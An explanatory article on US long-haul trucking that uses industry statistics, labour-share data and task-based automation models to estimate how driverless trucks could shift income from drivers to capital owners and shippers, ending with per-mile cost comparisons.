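# Driverless Trucks and the Shift of Income from Labour to Capital: The US Long-Haul Case

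## Long-haul trucking and how its income is divided

Long-haul trucking moves freight by heavy truck over long distances, usually between cities and often across several states. It employs several hundred thousand drivers in the United States, and a number of companies are working to replace them with software. If trucks drive themselves, some of the money that paid drivers may go to the companies that own the trucks, supply the software, or make the new equipment. Competition may also lower freight prices, which would leave part of the money with the businesses that ship goods and perhaps with their customers. How the money is divided depends a good deal on how the industry works now.

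The driverless trucks discussed here use Level 4 automation, the second-highest level on the scale engineers use to grade self-driving vehicles. A Level 4 truck drives with no human aboard, but only on set routes and in set conditions. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over, so the driver keeps the job. Developers have aimed Level 4 mostly at the highway part of a long trip, not at local deliveries, as BusinessMirror's *Automation Isn't About to Make Truckers Obsolete* (2019) pointed out.

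### Who moves the freight

A shipper is a business that pays to have freight moved, and a carrier is a company that moves it by truck. A business that moves its own freight, such as a grocery chain that restocks its shops with its own trucks, runs a private fleet, while a for-hire carrier sells the service to anyone. The fullest recent description of the for-hire side is *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It sets the boundary between local and long-distance freight at 150 miles, though other sources use different distances.

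Truckload carriers haul a full trailer of one shipper's goods straight to the receiver. The driver then often has to pull an empty trailer to the next load, and these "deadhead" miles earn the carrier nothing. Less-than-truckload carriers collect small shipments at a local terminal, combine them into a full trailer, drive it to another terminal and sort the goods again for delivery. Their long-distance drivers follow regular routes between terminals and know when they will be home. Truckload drivers usually do not know when they will be home, because their next destination depends on who has freight to move.

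In 2017 there were 31,908 long-distance general-freight truckload firms with employees, according to census figures reproduced by the National Academies, and the four largest took only about 15% of the revenue. A newcomer needs little capital, and carriers compete mainly on price. A carrier whose rivals can all buy the same driverless system will therefore struggle to keep any saving for itself.

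Small carriers often find freight through brokers, who match them with shippers. They also use load boards, where carriers offer lower and lower prices until a shipper accepts one. Larger carriers have the scale to bid in big shippers' own auctions.

### How drivers earn their pay

Most truckload drivers are employees who drive their carrier's equipment. The others are owner-operators, who own or lease their truck and run their own business. An independent owner-operator holds a federal permit to carry freight and finds their own loads. A leased-on owner-operator commits their truck and labour to one carrier for a period, and the carrier finds the loads and keeps part of the revenue.

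In an example from the National Academies, a shipper pays $2.50 a mile. An independent owner-operator receives all of it, but must buy the fuel and insurance, maintain the truck and eventually replace it. A leased-on owner-operator who brings only the tractor might receive 65%, or about $1.63, and one who also brings the trailer might receive 75%, or about $1.88. An employee hauling the same load earns much less per mile because the carrier bears the cost of the truck. An owner-operator's rate therefore covers both the driving and the truck, and the invoice does not list them separately.

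Employees, too, mostly earn by the mile. Carriers adopted this method when managers could not tell where a truck was until the driver called from a payphone, because paying by output kept drivers moving without a supervisor. Satellite tracking has since solved much of that problem, but pay by the mile persists. One likely reason is that the driver bears the cost of delays, since a driver waiting at a loading dock covers no miles. About 70% of the truckload carriers in a 2018 wage survey offered some payment for such waits, but the sample was small and the carriers had chosen to take part. In interviews for the National Academies, just over a third of drivers reported any pay for non-driving time such as waiting or breakdowns, and those who did said that it was rare and small. Federal law also exempts interstate carriers from paying their drivers overtime.

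When drivers are paid by the mile, their pay on any stretch of highway is the rate times the miles, so it is easy to work out how much money automation would free there. But drivers also inspect the truck, secure the cargo and deal with staff at both ends, often for no separate pay. A carrier without a driver aboard still needs someone to do that work, and may have to pay for tasks it used to get for nothing.

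Federal rules limit drivers' hours. According to the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's (FMCSA) *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*, a freight driver who has had 10 consecutive hours off may drive for up to 11 hours, all within 14 hours of coming on duty. The driver must take a 30-minute break after 8 hours of driving. Duty time is limited to 60 hours in 7 days or 70 hours in 8 days, and 34 consecutive hours off resets the count. There are exceptions for bad weather, short-haul work and split rest in a sleeper berth.

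A truck with one driver normally stands still for about ten hours between shifts. A carrier can avoid this by sending two drivers who take turns to sleep, but then it pays both. A driverless truck would not have to stop for a driver to rest, so it could run more miles in a year. The owner's gain from those extra miles would come on top of the saved wages, and it was never part of any driver's pay.

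### Are there two million long-haul drivers?

Accounts of driverless trucks often suggest that the United States has about two million long-haul drivers. *Robots for the Long Haul* (2017), from the Richmond Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, put the number of heavy-truck drivers at 1.8 million, "most of them driving long hauls". This belief probably comes from the government's careers guide. Its entry *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), counts 2,235,100 jobs in the occupation in 2024 and says that most tractor-trailer drivers are long-haul drivers.

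The count is sound, but the occupation is defined by the weight of the truck, not the distance driven, so it includes local drivers, such as those who deliver wet concrete. It covers anyone who drives a tractor-trailer or a truck with a capacity of at least 26,001 pounds, and it includes tow-truck drivers. Many of these people work for firms whose main business is not trucking. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in May 2023 wholesalers of nondurable goods employed 100,690 of them, makers of products such as concrete and glass employed 77,500, and waste collection firms employed 48,080.

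In its newest national count, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found 2,062,040 employed heavy-truck drivers in May 2025, with mean pay of $59,710 a year and median pay of $28.19 an hour. The count is lower than the 2024 figure largely because it excludes the self-employed, who held 7% of the jobs in 2024, or roughly 156,000. The truck transportation industry employed only 900,880 heavy-truck drivers in 2025, at median pay of $60,320 a year, according to the Bureau's *Truck Transportation*. Transport and warehousing as a whole, which also includes parcel companies, employed 1,187,590.

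Even 900,880 is not a count of long-haul drivers, because it includes local drivers at for-hire carriers and omits both the self-employed and the long-distance drivers of private fleets. The National Academies multiplied the roughly 737,000 employees of long-distance truckload carriers in 2017 by 57.8%, the proportion of heavy-truck drivers among trucking employees in more recent data. This gave an estimate of about 425,000 long-haul drivers, or one in five of the whole occupation. The method assumes that long-distance carriers have the same mix of drivers and other staff as the rest of trucking. That may make the estimate slightly wrong, but it is very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of four.

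Other specialists give similar estimates. Gittleman and Monaco (2020) argued in *Truck-Driving Jobs* that people often overcount drivers because they misread the federal classification. Kristen Monaco, then a BLS official, told the trade magazine Fleet Owner that there are 300,000 to 400,000 long-haul drivers. Long-haul truckload carriers probably employ a few hundred thousand drivers, and an uncertain number of owner-operators work alongside them. It is unclear how many of these drivers automation could displace, because their job includes more than highway driving.

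The 900,880 drivers in the trucking industry earned a mean of $61,540 in 2025, or about $55 billion in total before benefits. If the 425,000 long-distance truckload drivers earned the same average, they received about $26 billion of that.

### Labour's share of trucking income

To follow such sums from workers to owners requires a few terms from national accounting. Labour income means wages, salaries and benefits, plus the part of self-employed earnings that pays for the owner's own work. Capital income is what owners receive for the use of their assets, in the form of profit, interest or rent. Both come out of value added, which is an industry's revenue minus what it buys from other industries. For a carrier those purchases include fuel, tyres and outside repairs. Labour, capital and taxes divide the remainder, and the labour share is the fraction that goes to labour:

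labour share = labour income ÷ value added

Statisticians can observe what employers pay their employees far more easily than what the self-employed earn by their own work, so the usual shortcut is to divide employee compensation by value added. For trucking, both figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the US national accounts. Compensation comes from its yearly *Compensation of employees* series, and value added comes from its *Gross Domestic Product* series for the same industry. In 2025, compensation was $135.3 billion and value added was $248.8 billion, which gives 54.4%.

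| Year | Employee compensation ($bn) | Value added ($bn) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 53.2 | 85.6 | 62.2% |
| 2007 | 76.8 | 123.7 | 62.1% |
| 2013 | 82.5 | 134.5 | 61.3% |
| 2017 | 96.3 | 178.0 | 54.1% |
| 2022 | 133.2 | 259.5 | 51.3% |
| 2025 | 135.3 | 248.8 | 54.4% |

Total compensation did not fall over these years. Before adjusting for inflation it grew about two and a half times, while value added nearly tripled. Had employees kept their 1998 share, they would have received about $19 billion more in 2025 than they did. (These are all the industry's employees, mechanics and office staff included, and about a fifth of their compensation consists of benefits and employers' contributions.)

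Automation cannot explain this decline. Nearly all of it took place between 2013 and 2017, and the share in 2025 was slightly above its 2017 level. Driverless trucks were then at the demonstration stage, on far too small a scale to have moved billions of dollars from labour to capital. The Richmond Fed describes the most famous demonstration, in October 2016, when a truck from the start-up Otto carried some 52,000 cans of beer 120 miles down a Colorado highway while a driver sat in the back of the cab. Otto's rivals were still testing their trucks.

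Part of the fall in labour's share comes from the shortcut of counting only employee compensation as labour income. The value added that remains after employee compensation and taxes is called gross operating surplus. The Bureau of Economic Analysis defines it to include both corporate profits and proprietors' income, which covers owner-operators' earnings. When an employee buys a truck and does the same work as a business, labour income therefore seems to disappear and surplus seems to grow. INSEE, the French statistics office, uses the clearer term "mixed income" for sole proprietors' earnings in its definition of *Gross operating surplus*.

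The National Academies estimate that the share of trucking revenue going to firms without employees, mostly owner-operators, rose from 16.5% in 2013 to 20% in 2022. If their share of value added grew at the same rate, that change alone would have lowered the labour share from 61.3% to about 58.7%. The actual figure for 2022 was 51.3%, so the growth of owner-operators accounts for perhaps a quarter of the drop. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that the way owner-operators' income is classified explains only part of the decline.

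The surplus also includes depreciation. Trucks lose value as they wear out, and the money a carrier sets aside to replace them makes nobody richer. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Corporate capital consumption allowances* put this cost at $8.8 billion for trucking corporations in 1998 and $35.2 billion in 2022. If it is subtracted from value added, the labour share falls from 69% to 59% between those years, about ten points instead of eleven, so depreciation explains little of the past decline. It could distort the figures much more in future if carriers replace drivers with trucks full of costly sensors and computers.

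Profit in the ordinary sense is smaller and more volatile than the surplus. Trucking corporations made $8.7 billion before tax in 2019 and $26.2 billion in 2021, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Corporate profits before tax*. In 2019, about $87 billion of the industry's value added did not go to employees. Corporate profits and corporate depreciation account for only $34 billion of that. The other $53 billion or so covers taxes on production, the earnings and depreciation of unincorporated businesses, and various smaller items. (The subtraction is approximate because the Bureau has to rework company-wide profit data to fit its industry categories.) The surplus therefore includes the earnings of a great many people who drive their own truck, so not all of it is a return to wealthy owners.

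Driverless trucks would also make trucking's labour share harder to interpret. A carrier may pay a technology firm a fee per mile for the driving system, and this fee is a purchase from another industry, so it doesn't count towards trucking's value added. If trucking has value added of $100, of which employees receive $54, replacing $20 of wages with a $20 fee would reduce value added to $80 and compensation to $34. The labour share would fall from 54% to about 43%, but the carriers' owners would gain nothing. The $20 would go to the technology industry, where some of it would pay engineers' salaries and some might go to investors. Trucking's labour share would reflect the drivers' loss but would not show who received the money.

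### Income and wealth

All of these figures describe income, which is a flow measured in dollars per year. Wealth is a stock, the value of what a person or company owns on a given day. Income can shift without much transfer of wealth. A driver who loses a job at $60,000 a year loses income, but on that day still has the same house and savings. A carrier whose profit rises by $10,000 a year per truck gains income, which becomes wealth when the owners save it or when investors bid up the price of the company because they expect the gain to last.

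Calling this a "transfer" need not imply that anyone takes something from the driver. No payment passes from drivers to owners; a driver's wages stop, and somewhere else a profit rises or a price falls. The owners' gain need not equal the driver's loss. Suppose a driver loses $60,000 a year, the carrier's owners gain $15,000 and shippers save $45,000. Only a quarter of the driver's loss has then become capital income in trucking.

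## How automation moves income from labour to capital

Economists usually study this shift of income with a task model, in which production is a set of tasks and automation means that capital takes over some of them from workers. In freight, a driverless truck takes over the highway driving but leaves tasks such as loading and inspection to people, at least at first. Economists can then use simple algebra to work out how automation affects wages, the labour share and the return on capital.

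Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University, built the version that much later work starts from. Earlier models had often treated automation as a general improvement in capital, as if every machine had become better at what it already did. *Modeling Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) objects that, if doubling all inputs doubles output, better capital always raises wages, because each worker has more useful equipment. It lowers the labour share only if the "elasticity of substitution" between capital and labour, a measure of how readily firms replace one with the other when their relative cost changes, is above 1. Most estimates put it between 0.5 and 1, so on this view automation should raise both wages and the labour share. This may describe the effect of a better engine, which helps the truck's driver, but it does not fit a driverless truck, which replaces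 the driver.

### The task model in its simplest form

Suppose that all the tasks together have a size of 1 and that each receives the same fixed share of spending. Capital does a share I of the tasks and labour does the remaining 1 − I. Output is then

Y = (K/I)^I × (L/(1 − I))^(1 − I)

Y is output, K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labour. Capital is spread evenly over the automated tasks, so K/I is the amount of capital used in each of them. Similarly, L/(1 − I) is the amount of labour used in each of the other tasks. The exponents are the weights of the two groups of tasks in output. Acemoglu and Restrepo multiply this expression by a further term because capital and labour may be better at some tasks than at others. Leaving that term out amounts to choosing units so that one unit of capital does as much of any task as one unit of labour.

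The wage, w, is the price of a unit of labour, and r is the price of using a unit of capital for the same time. Since both do the same amount of work, w/r compares what a task costs with a worker and what it costs with a machine. At a ratio of 2, labour costs twice as much as capital for the same task. Firms automate only when the ratio is above 1. (In the full model the ratio differs from task to task, and the one that matters is the ratio in the task that firms have just automated.)

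In competitive markets each input earns what its last unit adds to output, so labour receives wL = (1 − I)Y and capital receives rK = IY. The labour share is therefore 1 − I. If capital does 40% of the tasks, labour receives 60% of income, and when capital takes over one more task in every hundred, labour's share falls to 59%. It falls by the same amount whether the machines are highly productive or only just worth buying. The formula is longer in the full model, where firms can substitute some tasks for others, but automation still lowers the labour share whatever the elasticity of substitution.

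### Wages when the capital stock is fixed

Labour's share of income can fall without the wage falling, because total income may have grown. The wage is w = (1 − I)Y/L, where 1 − I is labour's share, Y is total income and L is the number of workers. For a given L, the wage depends on how much automation raises Y and how much it lowers 1 − I.

To find the effect on output, take logarithms of the production formula:

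ln Y = I ln(K/I) + (1 − I) ln(L/(1 − I))

Now let I rise a little while K and L stay the same. Two leftover terms, −1 and +1, cancel, and the result is

d ln Y/dI = ln(K/I) − ln(L/(1 − I))

Dividing the two income equations above gives w/r = (K/I) ÷ (L/(1 − I)), so the right-hand side is just ln(w/r). The gain in output depends only on how much cheaper capital is than labour in the task. The effect on the wage follows:

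d ln w/dI = ln(w/r) − 1/(1 − I)

The first term is the productivity effect. Automation lowers costs and raises output, which raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks. The second term is the displacement effect, the fall in demand for labour because capital now does work that people used to do.

At I = 0.4, the displacement effect is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Automation raises the average wage only if ln(w/r) is larger than this, which means labour must cost more than about 5.3 times as much as capital in the newly automated task. If labour costs only twice as much, automating one more task in every hundred raises output by about 0.7% and lowers the wage by about 1%. The threshold rises as automation proceeds, from about 3.5 when capital does 20% of the tasks to about 12 when it does 60%.

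Capital's owners earn more in this case without saving or investing anything extra, because r also rises. In an economy with an income of $1,000, labour might receive $600 and capital $400. If labour again costs twice as much as capital, automating one more task in every hundred adds about $7 to total income. Labour's income falls by about $6 and capital's rises by about $13. Nearly half of the owners' gain is money that labour used to receive, and the rest is new output.

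Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just productive enough for firms to adopt but not much cheaper than the workers it replaces. Such technologies are the most likely to reduce demand for labour. If a driver costs a dollar for some stretch of highway and a driving system costs 95 cents, a carrier has a reason to switch. The driver loses the work, and only five cents is left to make freight cheaper or to spend on anything else. If the system costs 10 cents, the driver loses the same amount, but 90 cents is available, and whoever receives it will spend much of it on things that other people make. Workers as a whole would therefore do better if driverless trucks were either very cheap or too expensive to use than if they were only slightly cheaper than drivers.

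The threshold of 5.3 comes from the simplest version of the model, so it is unclear how far it applies to a real economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo give an example from the fuller version, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.7 and capital and labour are equally productive in every task. In that example, automation is profitable once the capital stock is worth more than two years of output, but it keeps lowering wages until the stock reaches about six and a half years of output. They put the US capital stock at about three years of output.

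### Wages when capital can grow

It is reasonable to treat the capital stock as fixed over a year or two, but not over decades, because a higher return encourages people to invest more. The opposite extreme is capital in elastic supply, meaning that firms can obtain as much as they want at an unchanged r. An individual carrier is already close to this position, because trucking is a small part of the US economy and an order for driverless trucks will hardly move interest rates.

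The wage effect is easiest to derive from costs. The cheapest way to make a unit of output costs r^I × w^(1 − I), and under competition the price equals that cost. Measure everything in units of output, so that the price is 1, and take logarithms:

I ln r + (1 − I) ln w = 0

If I rises while r stays the same, the equation can hold only if

d ln w/dI = ln(w/r)/(1 − I)

This is positive whenever w/r is above 1, so any automation that saves money raises the average wage. Competition prevents firms from keeping the saving, and suppliers of capital receive only r, so labour is the only input whose price can rise. Labour accounts for 60% of costs when I is 0.4, so a saving of 1% of costs allows a wage increase of about 1.7%.

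The table shows the effect of moving one more task in every hundred from labour to capital, starting from I = 0.4. The labour share falls from 60% to 59% in every row.

| Labour cost ÷ capital cost in the task | Output, capital fixed | Average wage, capital fixed | Average wage, capital in elastic supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +0.1% | −1.6% | +0.2% |
| 2 | +0.7% | −1.0% | +1.2% |
| 5.3 | +1.7% | 0.0% | +2.8% |
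| 10 | +2.3% | +0.6% | +3.8% |

So-so automation looks less harmful in the last column, but it still does workers very little good.

In the $1,000 economy with a cost ratio of 2, labour's income now rises by about $7 instead of falling by $6. Capital income rises by about $21, more than before, but this is the ordinary return on new capital. The capital stock has had to grow by more than 5%, and people had to consume less to fund that growth. A rise in capital income after automation can therefore be a windfall to people who already owned machines, a normal return on buying more of them, or a mix of both, and statistics on the labour share do not separate the windfall from the normal return.

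Capital also takes time to build up. In models where this happens slowly, the average wage can stay below its starting level for a generation, or most of a driver's working life, before it recovers.

### Caselli and Manning's theorem

The result for elastic capital is a special case of a more general one. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) examines whether new technology could harm workers on average, or even all workers. Its model allows for many kinds of goods and workers, and assumes almost nothing about the technology except that it never raises the cost of production at given wages and prices. The paper compares economies with more and less advanced technology after each has fully adjusted to its technology. Average real wages are higher in the more advanced economy as long as investment goods, such as machines, have not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Even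 if that condition fails, at least one type of worker must gain.

The proof is short when there is only one good and one type of worker. A firm pays for materials, X, at a price of 1, and for capital at the interest rate plus depreciation, r + δ. (Here r is the interest rate alone.) Labour receives what is left of gross output, F:

wL = F − X − (r + δ)K

Suppose technology, θ, improves. F rises directly. Firms will also change how much material and capital they use, but they were already buying each up to the point where the last unit added exactly what it cost, so small changes in X and K make no difference to what is left. The whole improvement goes to labour:

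L × dw/dθ = ∂F/∂θ, which is greater than zero

In this argument, Caselli and Manning assume constant returns to scale, a constant interest rate, perfect competition and a fixed supply of labour. For the version with many goods, they also assume that everyone divides their spending between goods in the same proportions, so that one price index applies to everyone.

Each of the main assumptions could fail. If the interest rate rises, labour's gain shrinks by the extra cost of the existing capital, and the wage can fall, as it did above when the capital stock could not grow. If production needs a scarce input other than labour, such as a rare earth needed to make robots (Caselli and Manning's example), the gains may go to whoever owns it. The result still holds under imperfect competition if firms' mark-ups over cost stay constant, but wages can fall if new technology lets firms raise their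 mark-ups. If robots could replace people at everything, labour would no longer be scarce. Wages and prices would both fall towards zero in the long run, and comparing settled economies would be of little help.

The condition about investment goods is less worrying for driverless trucks than it might seem. In most data, investment goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods. A driverless truck will cost more than an ordinary one, but in the theory a machine that nobody can yet make has an infinite price, so its arrival on the market counts as a fall in price.

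The paper's published version, Caselli and Manning (2019), concludes a little more cautiously that new technology is "unlikely" to lower the wages of all workers. The theorem is a strong argument against the claim that automation must impoverish workers in general. It is much less reassuring for people who drive trucks now, because it compares end points, leaves out the years in between, and mostly concerns averages.

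### Why drivers can lose when the average worker gains

The National Academies estimate that the United States has 425,000 long-haul drivers. If each lost $20,000 a year, the total loss would be $8.5 billion, or about $53 for each of the country's roughly 160 million workers. If every other worker gained $100 a year from cheaper goods and better-paid work, the average real wage would rise even though each driver was $20,000 worse off.

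Caselli and Manning show that all workers gain if they can move freely between occupations, because competition for the better jobs then keeps the gaps between wages constant. They have in mind people choosing their first career, for whom free movement is a reasonable assumption. If trucking pays badly in 2040, fewer 21-year-olds will train for it. But a 50-year-old who has spent 25 years learning to handle a loaded trailer on an icy hill has a valuable driving skill that is worth very little in a hospital or an office. Such a driver may also have been earning more than the next best job would pay.

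The task model can represent this if truck drivers form a separate group that can do only truck-driving tasks. Suppose these tasks receive 0.1% of all spending and capital replaces drivers in half of them. The drivers' share of total income then falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. Total income rises, but because trucking is so small, it rises by less than 0.1% even if drivers cost five times as much as the machines. The drivers' combined pay therefore falls by almost half. Whether this means lower pay per driver or fewer jobs depends on how many drivers can and do leave.

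This version of the model assumes that each task's share of spending is fixed, which may be too pessimistic. If cheap highway driving led shippers to send much more freight by road, local drivers would have more work at both ends of the trip. But the gain would go to drivers who are able and willing to do local work, and they are not necessarily the ones who lost long-haul jobs.

The effect of automation also seems to differ a great deal between occupations. *Robots and wage polarisation* (Adachi, 2024) found that industrial robots in the United States substitute for labour especially strongly in production and material-moving jobs. This is at best an analogy for driverless trucks, but it shows why one elasticity for the whole economy is a poor guide to what will happen to a particular group of workers.

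### New tasks

In the model so far, automation can only lower the labour share, so two centuries of mechanisation should have left labour with almost nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the main opposing force is the creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. These tasks enlarge labour's part of the list, so I falls and the labour share rises. In the simple model, if capital takes over 1% of tasks and new work for people then takes an equal share of spending away from automated tasks, the labour share returns to 60%. The labour share can stay constant over the long run only if the creation of new tasks keeps pace with automation.

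New tasks have not kept pace with automation recently. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, used US industry data to infer how much work automation had removed and how much new tasks had restored. Employment grew more slowly over the last three decades of their data than before. They attribute the slowdown to faster displacement of labour, especially in manufacturing, weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth. Nobody observes tasks directly on this scale, so the estimates depend on inferring changes in tasks from changes in industries' labour shares.

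The labour share depends heavily on the balance between automation and new tasks. In the simulation described in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), it drops as AI spreads and then settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear, or at about 60% if new tasks fully offset automation. These results follow from what the simulation assumes about new tasks, so they don't help predict how many there will be.

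Labour can also benefit when machines get better at tasks that capital already does. In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the "deepening" of automation and count it, along with capital accumulation, among the forces that raise demand for labour after the initial displacement. Once a highway route is driverless, a cheaper sensor lowers the cost of freight without putting another driver out of work.

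Neither force specifically helps the drivers who lost out. A driverless fleet will need technicians to maintain its sensors and staff to help trucks that get stuck, and cheaper freight may create jobs outside trucking. These jobs would all help restore the labour share. Former drivers will get some of them, but many will go to people with other training who live elsewhere.

### Falling labour shares with rising wages

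The United States now has roughly the combination in the table's last column, a lower labour share and a higher wage. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), labour received 52.7% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, pay and benefits per hour rose by 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4%.

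Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported a different measure, the Commerce Department's figure for employees' pay and benefits as a percentage of gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau's figure is higher partly because it includes an estimate of pay for the hours self-employed people work. The two levels are not comparable, but both series are at or near a record low.

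Three papers from 2026 try to explain how wages can rise while labour's share falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) is the boldest. The average wage equals the labour share times output per hour, so a fall in the share raises the wage if output per hour rises by more than enough to offset it. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. They fit a standard production function to data from the United States for 1954–2019 and from eleven other rich countries for 1995–2021 (1995–2020 for Japan). They estimate that the labour share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve countries. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the labour share, say from 60% to 59.4%, would raise the average wage by 2.4%. They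 credit the falling share with about 16% of the growth in US real wages over the period. In the other countries the share rose slightly, and they estimate that this held wage growth back by about 6%.

There is good reason to doubt the size of these estimates. Autor and Kausik hold capital per hour constant. In the simple task model with fixed capital, a wage gain that large would require labour to cost nearly 300 times as much as capital in the newly automated tasks. The trouble seems to lie in the units. When the elasticity of substitution is close to 1 (they estimate 0.92 for the United States), their formula implies that a falling labour share raises wages if

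ln k > 1/λ

where k is capital per hour of work and λ is the labour share. This has the same form as the condition derived above, ln(w/r) > 1/(1 − I), except that k has taken the place of w/r. But w/r is a pure ratio, whereas k is a sum of money per hour. Counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would lower ln k by almost 7, which could reverse the result. The theorem survives this objection, but the 2.4% and the 16% are not safe figures to rely on.

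Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, reaches a more modest conclusion with a different method. The model has ordinary capital, labour, and AI capital that can partly replace labour. The results depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI capital, and on α, the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. More AI capital lowers the labour share if σ is above 1 and raises the wage if σ is below 1/α. With α at 0.33, both happen for any σ between 1 and about 3. Yango sets σ at 2, so a 10% increase in AI capital raises output by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%, and lowers the labour share by 1.03%, or about half a percentage point. The wage gain is again a productivity effect (1.38%) minus a displacement effect (1.03%).

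Yango argues that values of σ above 3 lie outside the range of existing estimates. That may be right for the economy as a whole, but on a highway where a driving system can do everything the driver did, the system is a nearly perfect substitute for the driver. In Yango's model, wages fall when substitution is perfect.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) also account for the data that AI systems learn from. In their model, production generates data about each task, and the data makes capital better at it, so that labour "trains its own replacement". They mention self-driving vehicles as an example of companies gathering data this way. The outcome for wages depends on how easily the economy can substitute one task for another, compared with how quickly extra data loses its value. If substitution is hard enough, capital eventually takes over nearly all tasks, and wages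 rise at first and then stagnate. The last tasks take a very long time to automate because labour remains the cheaper way to do them. If substitution is easy, capital concentrates on the tasks with the most data, people keep the others, and wages keep growing. Wages also stagnate in the long run if capital can accumulate, even though output then grows explosively. Their result concerns an economy in which technology never stops changing, so it does not contradict Caselli and Manning's.

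### Evidence on US wages, and other explanations

If displacement matters, the pay of the workers most exposed to automation should have fallen behind. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this for the United States from 1980 to 2016. They divided the workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether people were born in the country. They estimated how much of each group's work automation had taken over, based on how many of its members did routine jobs in industries where automation had cut the labour share. They then compared these estimates with each group's real wage growth.

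The more exposed groups did much worse. Exposure to automation accounts for 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over those decades. The relationship hardly changes when Acemoglu and Restrepo control for market power, the decline of unions and other kinds of investment. They also find that automation can widen inequality a great deal while raising productivity only modestly, as one would expect from so-so technologies.

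Comparing groups shows which ones fell behind others, but it cannot by itself show whether automation raised or lowered wages overall. An effect common to all 500 groups would drop out of the comparison, so Acemoglu and Restrepo need a model to estimate it. The history also has little to do with truckers directly, because economists of the period usually classed truck driving as non-routine work, which machines could not yet do.

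The falling labour share is weaker evidence for automation than these wage comparisons, because many other things could have caused it. Autor and Kausik list globalisation, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change as the main alternatives to technology. Market power is the most important here. A firm that can raise its prices further above its costs makes more profit, and labour's share falls even without any automation. As Autor and Kausik acknowledge, wages would then fall too, with no gain in output to offset the loss. Automation and market power can also occur together, for instance if only two or three companies can supply a driving system that works.

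Housing explains part of the decline in the labour share on some measures. National accountants treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves, and count that rent mostly as capital income. When housing becomes more expensive, the labour share of the whole economy can fall even if nothing changes in workplaces. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves owner-occupied homes out of its nonfarm business figures, and the labour share in those figures has also reached a record low.

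The measured labour share also fell because national accountants began treating business spending on software and research as investment rather than as a running cost. This raised measured value added and capital income without changing anyone's pay. The earnings of the self-employed and the depreciation of equipment also make the labour share harder to measure, including in trucking, where it fell before driverless trucks could have affected it.

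## What a driverless truck saves and costs per mile

Whether driverless trucks are a "so-so" technology depends on how much cheaper they make each mile. The driver is the largest single cost of running a truck, but a carrier that removes the driver doesn't save that full amount, because it must still pay for the driving system and the driver's other tasks.

### What a mile costs today

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research body, collects carriers' costs every year. According to its *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), running a truck cost an average of $2.336 a mile in 2025. Driver wages made up $0.818 of this and benefits $0.210, together 44%. Truck and trailer purchases, loan instalments and leases came to $0.404, repairs and maintenance to $0.215, tyres to $0.050, and insurance premiums to $0.106. The remaining $0.53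 or so was mostly fuel, with some tolls, permits and licences.

The average truck ran 85,991 miles that year. At that mileage, a carrier spent about $88,000 on each truck's driver and about $35,000 on the truck and its trailers.

These averages cover truckload carriers, less-than-truckload carriers and specialised fleets such as tankers, so they don't describe any particular long-haul route. A driver who covers more miles than average for the same yearly pay costs the carrier less per mile.

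### Running the truck for more of the week

Developers promise that a driverless truck will run far more miles a year, and that this will make each mile cheaper. Whether it does depends on the type of cost:

cost per mile = F/M + v

The truck's cost per mile is F/M + v. F is the yearly cost of having the truck even if it never moves, including loan interest and licence fees. M is the number of miles it runs that year, and v is the cost each mile adds, including fuel, tyres and most repairs. Running the truck more lowers F/M but not v.

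A truck loses value partly through age and partly through mileage. ATRI found an average truck age of 3.6 years, which suggests that carriers keep trucks for about seven years and sell them after about 600,000 miles. At 225,000 miles a year, a driverless truck would reach that mileage in under three years. If the owner then had to replace it, they would save interest but still buy one truck for every 600,000 miles.

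Trailers complicate this further. Truckload carriers have three trailers for every truck, presumably because trailers spend so much time at loading docks, and driverless tractors don't make loading or unloading faster.

If half of the $0.404 depends on time and half on miles, doubling the truck's yearly mileage would cut the cost to about $0.30 a mile. Doubling it again would save only another five cents. Even unlimited mileage would save only 20 cents a mile in total, compared with the $1.03 a mile that the driver costs.

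It is also unclear how many more miles a driverless truck can run. Federal rules limit drivers to 70 duty hours in 8 days. A driver who spent all of those hours driving at 55 miles an hour would cover about 175,000 miles a year, twice ATRI's average. The rest of the time goes on waiting, loading, days at home and lack of work, and ATRI notes that carriers left a significant number of trucks parked in 2025 because there was too little freight. A driverless truck would not need days at home, but it would still sit idle when freight is short.

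Aurora, a Pittsburgh developer of driving systems, has published the most detailed figures on the other side. Its *Investor Presentation* (2026) compares a human-driven truck making three trips a week on the 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix with a driverless truck making eight. Three is about right for one person, since each trip takes 18 hours at 55 miles an hour and the weekly limit on a driver's hours allows little more than three. But eight trips would take about 145 of the 168 hours in a week, leaving under three hours per trip for loading, fuelling, inspection and any problems.

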